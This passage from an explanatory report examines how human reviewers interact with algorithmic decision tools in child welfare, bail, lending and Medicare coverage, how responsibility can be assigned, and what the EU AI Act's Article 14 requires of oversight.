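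If the tool had decided alone, 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The original analysis found almost the same reduction in the gap.

Part of that reduction depends on the researchers' assumption that, without the workers, every child the tool rated as high risk would be investigated. That was 58% of all the children, more than the workers investigated. Under a stricter rule, with only the children in the tool's mandatory group investigated, the rates would have been 32.5% for Black children and 20.8% for white children, a smaller gap of 11.7 points. The workers' decisions were more equal than the tool's under either rule, but the difference was smaller under the stricter one.

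The workers may not have been correcting the tool's bias deliberately. Before they had the tool, they investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. The gap was about the same with the tool, although De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that the tool changed which children they investigated. The workers prevented the disparity that full automation would have added, which is valuable, but the disparity in their own decisions remained almost unchanged.

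The new data reversed the finding on accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the new one, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also doubt the measure, because an investigation can affect the outcomes the tool predicts and the workers did not agree that these were the right outcomes to judge by.

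An experiment elsewhere suggests that a tool can also reduce disparities in workers' decisions. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) compared decisions made with and without access to an algorithm's risk score. With access, racial disparities in workers' investigations of children with low scores were smaller. The paper suggests that a low score may have led workers to revise a stereotype they would otherwise have relied on. These workers were sensitive to cultural differences and wanted more equal treatment, so the effect might not appear among people with other beliefs.

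In Allegheny, human reviewers kept the tool's disparity from affecting families, but in this experiment the tool reduced the disparity in people's decisions. Whether human review makes a process fairer therefore depends partly on whether the model or the reviewer was more biased to begin with.

### Kentucky's lenient recommendations

A recommendation that is the same for everyone can still widen a racial gap if some reviewers follow it more than others. Kentucky's judges already received a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money for release if the predicted risk was low or moderate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which received no recommendation, before and after the law.

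The recommendation raised the share of white defendants released without having to pay by 17.5 percentage points and the share of Black defendants by 9.4 points. Before the law took effect, judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races similarly. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because more of them had high risk scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so about 6 points came from the judges' discretion.

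Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. Selective adherence, in which a judge follows the advice for white defendants but ignores it for Black defendants, explains little of it. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everyone. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of Black defendants a judge saw went with a response about 4 points smaller.

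In an invented example, Judge One sees 950 white and 50 Black defendants and grants lenient bail to half of each group. Judge Two sees 500 of each and grants it to 30% of each group. Both judges treat the two races identically, so neither judge's files alone would reveal why 43% of white defendants and 32% of Black defendants receive lenient bail across the two courts.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright's 2019 paper on Kentucky found both this difference between judges and more frequent overrides of low and moderate scores for Black defendants. The 2024 analysis makes the second explanation seem less important but doesn't rule it out. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), focuses on the recommendation's overall effect. It estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the border between moderate and high risk, after accounting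 for judges who might have ignored the predictions before the law required them to look.

Megan Stevenson studied the same law in 2018. According to Albright, she too found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient, and that the change in racial disparities disappeared once she accounted for each court changing in its own way. The Intercept (2020) reported her finding that the law's initial effect soon faded, with more than half of it gone by the beginning of 2016. An evaluation that ended after a year might have greatly overestimated what the recommendation achieved.

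Albright measured the Kentucky gap between people with the same risk score, who might still have behaved differently after release. She didn't measure whether the judges' overrides predicted misconduct better than the recommendations did. Her results show that discretion widened a disparity, but not whether it made the public safer.

### Recommendations at sentencing

Stevenson also studied sentencing in Virginia with Jennifer Doleac. Albright cites their work as evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score, and that decision-makers may respond to algorithms differently depending on a person's age or social class.

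Accuracy is hard to assess at sentencing because judges may legally pursue several aims at once. A judge may give a short sentence to someone with a high risk score out of mercy rather than disagreement with the prediction, so an increase in reoffending would not necessarily show that the judge was mistaken.

Maryland provided another natural test, because people had made errors in calculating its sentencing recommendations. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave. Like Allegheny's workers, though, the judges did not always follow mistaken advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that for violent offences, judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations than mistakenly harsh ones.

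### Judges compared with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured accuracy and racial disparity across 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest and release for the rest. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

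The law required judges to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, which meant missing court or being arrested again. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 128 of them commit misconduct. If only 112 of the 800 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking raised the misconduct rate from 14% to 16%.

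The judge detained some of the defendants with the lowest scores, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from other judges' cases. The court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random within a shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released therefore approximates the rate that would result from releasing everyone below that score.

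By this method, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

Releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of about 14.7%, below the 15.9% among the people the judges chose to release. The difference could be due to chance, because the 14.7% has a standard error of one point. If it is real, the judges tended to detain the safer defendants.

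The judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime even if more people missed court, so Angelova and colleagues tested several possibilities. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The main findings were unchanged when the paper appeared in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

Research in other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite evidence that when doctors departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat, they usually had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

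### Gains and losses on both aims

Angelova and colleagues also compared how often white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct were released. About a third of the judges produced a smaller gap than the algorithm did. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, though they did not eliminate the disparity.

If a third of the judges narrowed the gap and only 10% were more accurate than the algorithm, then at least 23% narrowed the gap but were less accurate than the algorithm, and at least 57% were less accurate and did not narrow the gap. The table lists these groups alongside the other cases.

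| Reviewers | Comparison | Accuracy | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% of bail judges | Algorithm at the same release rate | Higher | Usually smaller |
| At least 23% of bail judges | Algorithm at the same release rate | Lower | Smaller |
| At least 57% of bail judges | Algorithm at the same release rate | Lower | No smaller |
| Allegheny workers given wrong scores | Following the displayed score | Probably higher | Not compared |
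| Allegheny workers in general | Tool deciding alone | Unclear | Smaller |
| Kentucky judges | Always following the recommendation | Not measured | Larger |

Roughly a quarter to a third of these inaccurate judges may have given up some accuracy to treat people more equally, but most of the others gave up accuracy without reducing the gap between groups.

The last row of the lending table shows the opposite trade-off, in which accuracy improves but the gap widens. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that when people receive a machine's predictions, their performance may improve, though not to the machine's level, while their decisions become more unequal by race or social class.

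Experiments by Green and Chen suggest one way this could happen. According to Government Technology, participants who saw risk predictions gave more weight to the chance that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested, and less to other considerations, such as the harm of disrupting the life of someone who had not been convicted. Because Black defendants were more likely to have high predicted risk, this shift led to harsher decisions for them and widened the racial gap. Participants did not seem to realise that their priorities had changed. A court that counted every override could still miss this effect, because it occurs even when people never consciously disagree with the score.

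### What the better reviewers knew

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. They trained a new algorithm to imitate the judges' release decisions, using only the information available to the original algorithm. The more skilled judges made better decisions than the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests that their additional information helped. The less skilled judges made worse decisions than the imitation of them, so whatever else they considered made their decisions less accurate.

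The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. A court could not have identified the skilled judges from their number of overrides, years of experience, politics or law degrees. Only a police background made a clear difference, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group.

In a survey, the skilled judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the less skilled judges said they put more weight on demographic factors such as race. This may help explain why accuracy and fairness went together. A judge who treats race as a sign of danger will wrongly detain some people, and those same decisions will widen the racial gap. A judge who considers whether a defendant can afford bail may avoid jailing someone just because he is poor.

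Allegheny's workers also had information besides the score. They heard the call or read what the caller had said, and could look up the family's records, which were still correct when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped but cannot separate their effects, and they ask whether workers trained after the tool arrived would do as well.

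The tool did not explain its score. Listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the records themselves.

Whether people follow or override an algorithm also depends on the kind of decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where the answer can in principle be discovered, such as whether an engine has failed. In predictions about people, researchers more often find algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes. A judge cannot find out for certain whether a defendant will return to court. She can always find a reason to think that this defendant is an exception, and a wrong prediction does not prove that the algorithm was unreasonable.

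### What reviewers stand to lose, and what they can learn

Judges may face public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime, but they will probably never hear about it if they detain someone who would have caused no trouble. Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendation changed this balance by letting judges share the blame if a release went wrong. It added little information about the defendant, since judges already had the risk predictions. Lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common even for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors.

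This may also explain why the recommendation affected some judges more than others. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that those in more racially mixed places may have felt less protected by the recommendation. Her data fit this explanation but do not prove it. The Intercept reports that judges faced no penalties for ignoring the scores.

Stronger pressure to follow an algorithm does not necessarily make people use it better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. The additional detentions did little to reduce misconduct.

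Bail judges also get poor feedback. They can find out that someone they released has been rearrested, but never that someone they detained would have been safe to release. A judge who learns only from her visible mistakes will tend to become harsher, even if she already detains too many people.

Angelova and colleagues found that less skilled judges became much more likely to detain defendants with low risk scores after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. That arrest gave almost no information about the next defendant, and the additional detentions did not noticeably reduce misconduct. The effect was strongest for people who resembled those typically arrested for serious violence, so an overreaction to one case could mainly affect people who happened to look similar.

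Judges did not seem to correct such mistakes with practice. Those with more years of experience were no more accurate, and those who did badly in the first half of the period tended to do badly in the second. If one judge's predicted misconduct rate, relative to the algorithm's, was one point worse than another's in the first half, it was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second.

None of these field studies varied the feedback that reviewers received, so we don't know how much the judges would have improved if they had learned the results of their overrides. The skilled judges show that people can improve on an algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. But every judge had the same freedom to override the algorithm, and the other 90% made decisions less accurate when they did.

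## Holding someone answerable for the decision

Suppose the lender's model uses a monthly income of $2,400 for an applicant whose payslip says $4,200. The model rejects her application, the loan officer signs the refusal, and she complains. For anyone to be accountable to her, the lender must have a record of what happened and give her the real reason. Some person or body must also answer for the decision, and a forum must be able to judge that answer and order a remedy.

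### From the record to the remedy

The record should contain the income the model used, the version of the model, what the officer could see on her screen and what she decided. If the lender keeps only the refusal letter, it cannot tell whether the officer ignored the payslip or never saw it. She should have to explain why if she ignored it, but if she never saw it, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed her screen. The lender has to save this information when she makes the decision, because it may have replaced the model before the complaint arrives.

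The reason given for a decision has to be the one that produced it. A loan officer who signed off on an AI's refusal without reading the file can go back to it after a complaint and find an acceptable reason, such as the applicant's short time at her current address. That may be a legitimate ground for refusing a loan, but it is not why the lender refused this one. Giving that reason also harms the applicant, who will spend her effort arguing about her address while the incorrect income figure that led to the refusal stays in the record.

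The person who answers for a lending decision needs access to the record and the authority to speak for the lender. Having their name at the bottom of a letter does not guarantee either. They could answer to a court, a regulator or the lender's own complaints department, provided that body can see the record and rule against the lender's staff. It needs the record because it cannot judge the decision from the lender's summary alone.

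Correcting the record of her income and deciding again may be enough for this applicant, unless she has already lost the house she wanted to buy. But if the software misread her payslip, it probably misread other applicants' payslips too, and the lender should look for those applicants even if they never complained. The law where an applicant lives determines how much of this she can demand.

### What the officer, the lender and the provider answer for

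The complaint may reach only the officer, because the applicant knows only her name. But the lender and the company that built the model made choices she could not make.

| | Controls | Should be able to explain | In the case of the wrong income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | How she reads the file and whether she overrides | Why she accepted or changed this output | Whether she compared the record with the payslip |
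| Deployer | Which model to use, the reviewer's workload, targets and powers | Why it relied on the model and on this form of review | Why officers had two minutes per file |
| Provider | Design, testing and instructions | What it knew about the model's faults and what it told the deployer | Whether it knew that the software misread payslips |

One party's responsibility does not cancel another's. Under the definition that Sterz and colleagues use, a reviewer and a deployer are both responsible for a risk if each could have prevented it, knew enough to do so and was free to act. Their shares of the blame therefore do not have to add up to 100%, although their shares of any compensation do.

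### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective reviewer needs power over the outcome, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions (she must want to do the job properly). She may lose self-control through exhaustion or in a job too dull for anyone to concentrate on. The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so in their account an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions.

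Someone can therefore be fully responsible and completely ineffective. Their example is a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. He is to blame because he has the power, the knowledge and the self-control. A conscientious officer with good intentions but only two minutes per file may not know enough to be either effective or responsible.

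These conditions help sort the 400 errors the loan officer let through in the earlier example. The case against her is clearest for the 80 she recognised but did not override. If she left them alone to avoid an awkward conversation with her manager, she still had the power to act by Sterz and colleagues' standard, which counts an unattractive option as a real one. If the lender's software discarded her overrides, she did not have that power. To hold her answerable for the 200 she never noticed, the lender would have to show that the evidence was in the file and that she had time to read it.

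One problem with this account is that, taken literally, it implies that an officer who spends the afternoon watching films isn't responsible for approving wrong outputs, because she doesn't know they are wrong. The natural reply is that she is responsible for her earlier decision to stop reading, when she knew what her job was and could have done it. That reply doesn't apply to an officer whose manager doubled her caseload, because she made no such decision.

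In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical account that grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) also look beyond the final moment. They propose two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Tracing requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

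If the lender wants to judge people only on their ability to repay, but its model marks them down for career breaks that have no bearing on that ability, the model fails the tracking condition even if an officer signs the decision. Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent, because the provider's engineers may understand the model but not how the lender uses it, while the officer knows lending but not the model. The lender can properly trace the decision only to someone who understands both, who could well be a manager who never sees an individual file.

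### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame may fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator contributed to the operators' mistakes.

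*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its software had no category for someone crossing outside a crosswalk and spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, and the employee took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

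The warning came too late to help, but the employee might have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. She had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, yet only the employee was held criminally liable. Elish's idea fits the case because of how the blame was distributed, even though the employee was at fault.

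The same test works for a reviewer in an office. If a lender dismisses a loan officer for signing off on wrong refusals but doesn't change the caseload, the screen or the model, her successor will probably sign off on similar ones.

### Green's objection and the institutional alternative

Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argues that people are unable to do what most of them require. In his view, the policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe to use. When criticized, both the agency and the company that sold it the software can blame the official who makes the final decision.

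Michigan's unemployment agency made fraud accusations that were often wrong even after a person had reviewed them. If the law had merely required human review, the agency could have complied and kept falsely accusing people.

Human reviewers sometimes do the job well. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed and point to cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, as Allegheny County's hotline workers often did when the screening tool showed scores that were too low. Such cases weaken any claim that oversight never works, but they don't help an agency that hasn't checked whether its own staff can do the same.

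Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. A benefits agency, for example, would have to plant errors in a trial and count how many its officials found, rather than simply state that an official checks each payment.

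Institutional oversight has weaknesses too. An agency that has already paid for a system has a reason to justify using it, and an approval based on last year's trial may not hold after the model or the population changes. Delaying a system also does harm if the people who currently make the decisions are worse than the algorithm, as most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues were. Green's proposal can take this into account, because the agency could include a comparison of the algorithm with those people in its case.

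An approved system will still make mistakes about individuals, and someone will have to correct them. A family whose payment was wrongly stopped cannot learn why from the institution's approval of the system. Green's argument is therefore stronger against relying on reviewers to make a bad system acceptable than against having anyone examine decisions. His claim that oversight policies let organisations avoid accountability also needs evidence from each setting, since a law can require human review and still hold the organisation liable for the system's results.

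### Whether explaining a decision makes it harder to assign responsibility

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* claims an unavoidable trade-off between explaining how a system reached a decision and establishing who is responsible for it. It compares three arrangements. In trivial monitoring, a person can only stop the process. In an endpoint action, the person makes one real choice at the end. In an involved interaction, the system repeatedly prompts the person for a judgement and uses each answer in its next steps.

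According to the paper, repeated questions make the process easier to explain because they break one large black box into several smaller ones, with a readable question and answer between them. But they also create a long chain of human and machine contributions, and it may be impossible to tell which one caused a bad result. When a person instead makes a single decision at the end, it is easy to see what they did, but the rest of the process stays hidden.

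We can test the claim with an invented loan application. The applicant needs 60 points and starts with 50. An officer judges whether he had a good reason for a career break and whether his new job is secure, and each "yes" adds 6 points. She wrongly answers "no" to both, so the lender refuses him. Correcting one answer would give him 56 points, still too few, but correcting both would give him 62 and a loan. Neither answer is *the* cause, so the paper is right that a longer chain can make causes hard to separate.

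The officer should still answer for the refusal, because the officer gave both answers. If the provider had preset one of them to "no", the officer and the provider would each have to justify their own part. We can decide who must explain a contribution without knowing what fraction of the result it caused.

Records can also reduce the problem. If the lender keeps the answers and the exact version of the model, it can rerun the application with different answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, far too many for a person to check but not for a computer running a simple scoring model. Rerunning the application is much harder if later questions depend on earlier answers, because changing one answer may lead to questions nobody asked the officer. It is also harder if the system can give different outputs for the same input, as language models often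 do.

The other half of the trade-off is less convincing. When an officer clicks "approve" on an output she cannot understand, the record identifies her as someone to blame, which is how a crumple zone forms. But under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, she may not be morally responsible, because she didn't know enough. A better explanation could make her more responsible by giving her the knowledge she lacked. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* itself warns against treating the person as a scapegoat in any of the three arrangements.

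The trade-off is real for some complicated systems, but the paper does not show that it is unavoidable. Its argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of how well investigators assign responsibility under each arrangement.

Courts may be able to divide liability even when nobody can separate the causes of a harm. The paper cites British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. No one could prove which employer's fibres caused the disease, so the court based each employer's liability on its share of the exposure. The comparison has limits, because a court can estimate years of exposure to asbestos, but there is no obvious common measure of what a lender and a provider each contributed to a refusal.

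### Being answerable can make reviewers better or worse

Accountability is supposed to improve decisions as well as provide explanations afterwards. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested its effect on decisions in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those who were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unreported problems and followed fewer wrong instructions.

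The effect depended on what the students had to answer for. Groups answerable for their response time or for a separate target-tracking task did not show the same benefit. A lender that holds officers to account for the number of files they finish should therefore not expect them to find more errors.

An earlier study with professional pilots, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), was less encouraging, since telling the pilots they were accountable made no difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. A careful pilot may both feel more accountable and check more often, so the study cannot show that the feeling caused the checking. Both studies also used simulators, where a mistake harms nobody.

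Accountability can also make a reviewer more deferential. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may leave an output alone if she fears she can't justify changing it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, helps explain when this happens. People tend to say what their audience wants to hear if they know what that is. They think more self-critically if they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know.

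In terms of signal detection theory, closer checking can raise an officer's sensitivity, but blame alone changes only how much evidence she requires before she overrides the model. Suppose the officer from the earlier example, with the same model and sensitivity, sets her threshold to minimise her expected blame.

| What the lender blames her for | Likelihood ratio she requires | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
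|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors and wrong overrides equally | 9 | 253 | 125 | 872 |
| Wrong overrides three times as much | 27 | 84 | 16 | 932 |
| Missed errors three times as much | 3 | 521 | 621 | 1,100 |

Blaming a loan officer more for wrongly overriding the AI cuts the number of errors she corrects to a third. Blaming her more for missing the AI's errors makes her correct more of them, but she then adds more errors than she removes. A lender that wants its officers to be more accurate has to judge both kinds of mistake by the harm they do, and give officers the time and information to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

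A target for agreeing with the model is worse than any of these because it penalises correct overrides as well as wrong ones, so an officer who cared only about meeting the target would never override the model.

### nH Predict and the end of rehabilitation care

A dispute over care for older Americans involves most of these problems. Under Medicare Advantage, private companies such as UnitedHealthcare provide coverage through Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealthcare's sister company naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, including in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation.

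naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict. It compares a patient with past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last, how much therapy the patient will need and where they will go afterwards. The complaint, as Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes it, puts the number of patients in the database at 6 million.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the two kinds of reviewer who then handle the case. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, works with the patient and the facility, and can approve more care but cannot deny it. If the coordinator can't determine that the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, a licensed doctor who reviews the patient's clinical information and can end coverage.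 naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

This division of power is sensible on paper, since only a doctor can make the decision that hurts the patient. The controversy is about the pressure on the coordinators. According to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*, the health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that employees had been under pressure to use the technology to cut costs. The HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

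If that target applied to each patient, a coordinator would have less than five hours of leeway on a projected stay of 20 days. If it applied to her average, she could give one patient a longer stay than projected only if others had shorter ones. Either way, her employer would judge her by how closely patients' stays matched the estimate, whether or not the estimate was right.

UnitedHealth Group replies that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care. It says that only medical directors issue denials, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Coordinators use the tool's estimate to plan the patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs care, though they make the final choice of date. UnitedHealthcare also told The Minnesota Star Tribune that its clinicians use the tool to suggest care and help families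 plan (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

The insurer's account and the report of a target could both be true. Suppose that coordinators refer 100 patients to the doctors, who deny further care to 30. If a target then leads coordinators to refer 200 similar patients, the doctors will deny care to about 60, even if none of them looks at the estimate or changes their standards. The tool will have helped to double the denials by affecting which patients the doctors review. To find out whether something like this happened, an investigator would need the dates of the reviews, the estimates and the coordinators' targets, as well as the doctors' reasons.

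Patients may find it hard to learn any of this. They receive a notice when cover for a stay is ending, but UnitedHealth Group says they get a detailed explanation only if they appeal. According to Medscape, the complaint alleges that employees could not share the tool's reports with patients and doctors who asked about extending care.

Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his care although a physical therapist's notes still described his muscles as paralysed and weak. He appealed and lost, stayed in the facility for about another year until he died, and paid roughly $150,000. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the insurer admits it did not cover his care after the denial but disputes most of the allegations.

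The plaintiffs claim that the tool has a "90% error rate". As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, the figure comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 could include very few mistakes or many. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but many who deserved care may have been too ill to try. A reversal also doesn't show that nH Predict's estimate was wrong, or that the estimate led to the denial.

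The allegation does show how an appeal process can fail to discipline an insurer. With those numbers, the insurer would have to pay for care in 180 cases, while 99,820 denials would stand. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, the insurer would have little financial reason to make fewer mistakes.

The case also shows how narrow the question before a forum can be. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can therefore consider whether people made the decisions, but not whether Lokken and the others were entitled to more care under Medicare.

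To answer even that question, the plaintiffs need records that only the insurer has. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge required UnitedHealth Group to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The insurer must also produce records from its internal AI Review Board and records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. Those personnel records could confirm or refute the reports about targets. The insurer does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules.

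The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That makes the plaintiffs' theory more plausible, but naviHealth's staff and policies arrived at the same time as the tool, so the finding doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the tool.

In May 2026, the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. On 1 September she let the insurer add a new defence and asked both sides to propose later dates for some of the remaining deadlines, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). When UnitedHealth Group filed its amended answer three days later, the court had not certified the case as a class action or decided whether nH Predict had replaced the doctors.

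## What the law asks the reviewer to do

The insurer in the nH Predict case had promised its customers that people would make the decisions, so the court is examining whether they did. Laws in Europe and parts of the United States also govern human involvement in such decisions. Some require that a person be able to step in, some restrict decisions that no person really makes, and others let affected people ask for a human review afterwards.

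The EU's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed of these laws, imposes duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. These include most AI used for credit scoring, recruitment or access to public services (listed in Annex III), and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules on human review do not apply yet, but they show what legislators expect of a reviewer.

### What Article 14 enables the reviewer to do

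The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It therefore supplements those requirements, and a provider should not rely on it to make up for a badly tested model.

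Health and safety clearly belong to the safety purpose. Fundamental rights bring in fairness, because they include the right not to suffer discrimination. Corrêa and colleagues conclude from this that Article 14 also aims to address bias. But they find that the Act mentions fairness only five times in 144 pages and never defines it in the binding part, so a reviewer cannot learn from it which disparities are unfair.

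The Act does not sort its provisions by purpose. The table shows which purpose each one mainly serves.

| Provision | What it requires | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a) | The reviewer can understand the system's abilities and limits and detect anomalies | Safety |
| Article 14(4)(b) | She can remain aware of automation bias | Safety and fairness |
| Article 14(4)(c) | She can interpret the output correctly | Safety and fairness |
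| Article 14(4)(d) | She can decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Safety and fairness |
| Article 14(4)(e) | She can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | Safety |
| Article 14(5) | Two people confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it | Safety and fairness |
| Article 26(2) | The deployer chooses competent reviewers and gives them authority and support | All three |
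| Article 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system and suspends it if it presents a risk | Safety and fairness |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer keeps the system's logs | Accountability |
| Article 26(11) | The deployer tells people that it is using the system on them | Accountability |
| Article 86 | The deployer explains its decision to the affected person | Accountability |

Article 14 requires the provider to make these actions possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It does not require anyone to examine every output. A lender could let its model decide all 10,000 applications while a supervisor watched, as long as she could understand the system, override its decisions and stop it.

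A stop button is less useful for a lending model than for a factory robot. Stopping the model leaves applicants waiting until someone decides their cases by hand, and nobody will stop it over a disparity between groups unless someone has measured that disparity.

Understanding the system can be difficult even for the provider. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for the developers of recruitment software. They focus on software that uses another company's general-purpose model to read résumés, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The Act holds the provider, the company that builds the recruitment system, responsible for compliance, but the provider may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. It then cannot pass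 that information on to the employer, whose recruiters may struggle to oversee the system without it.

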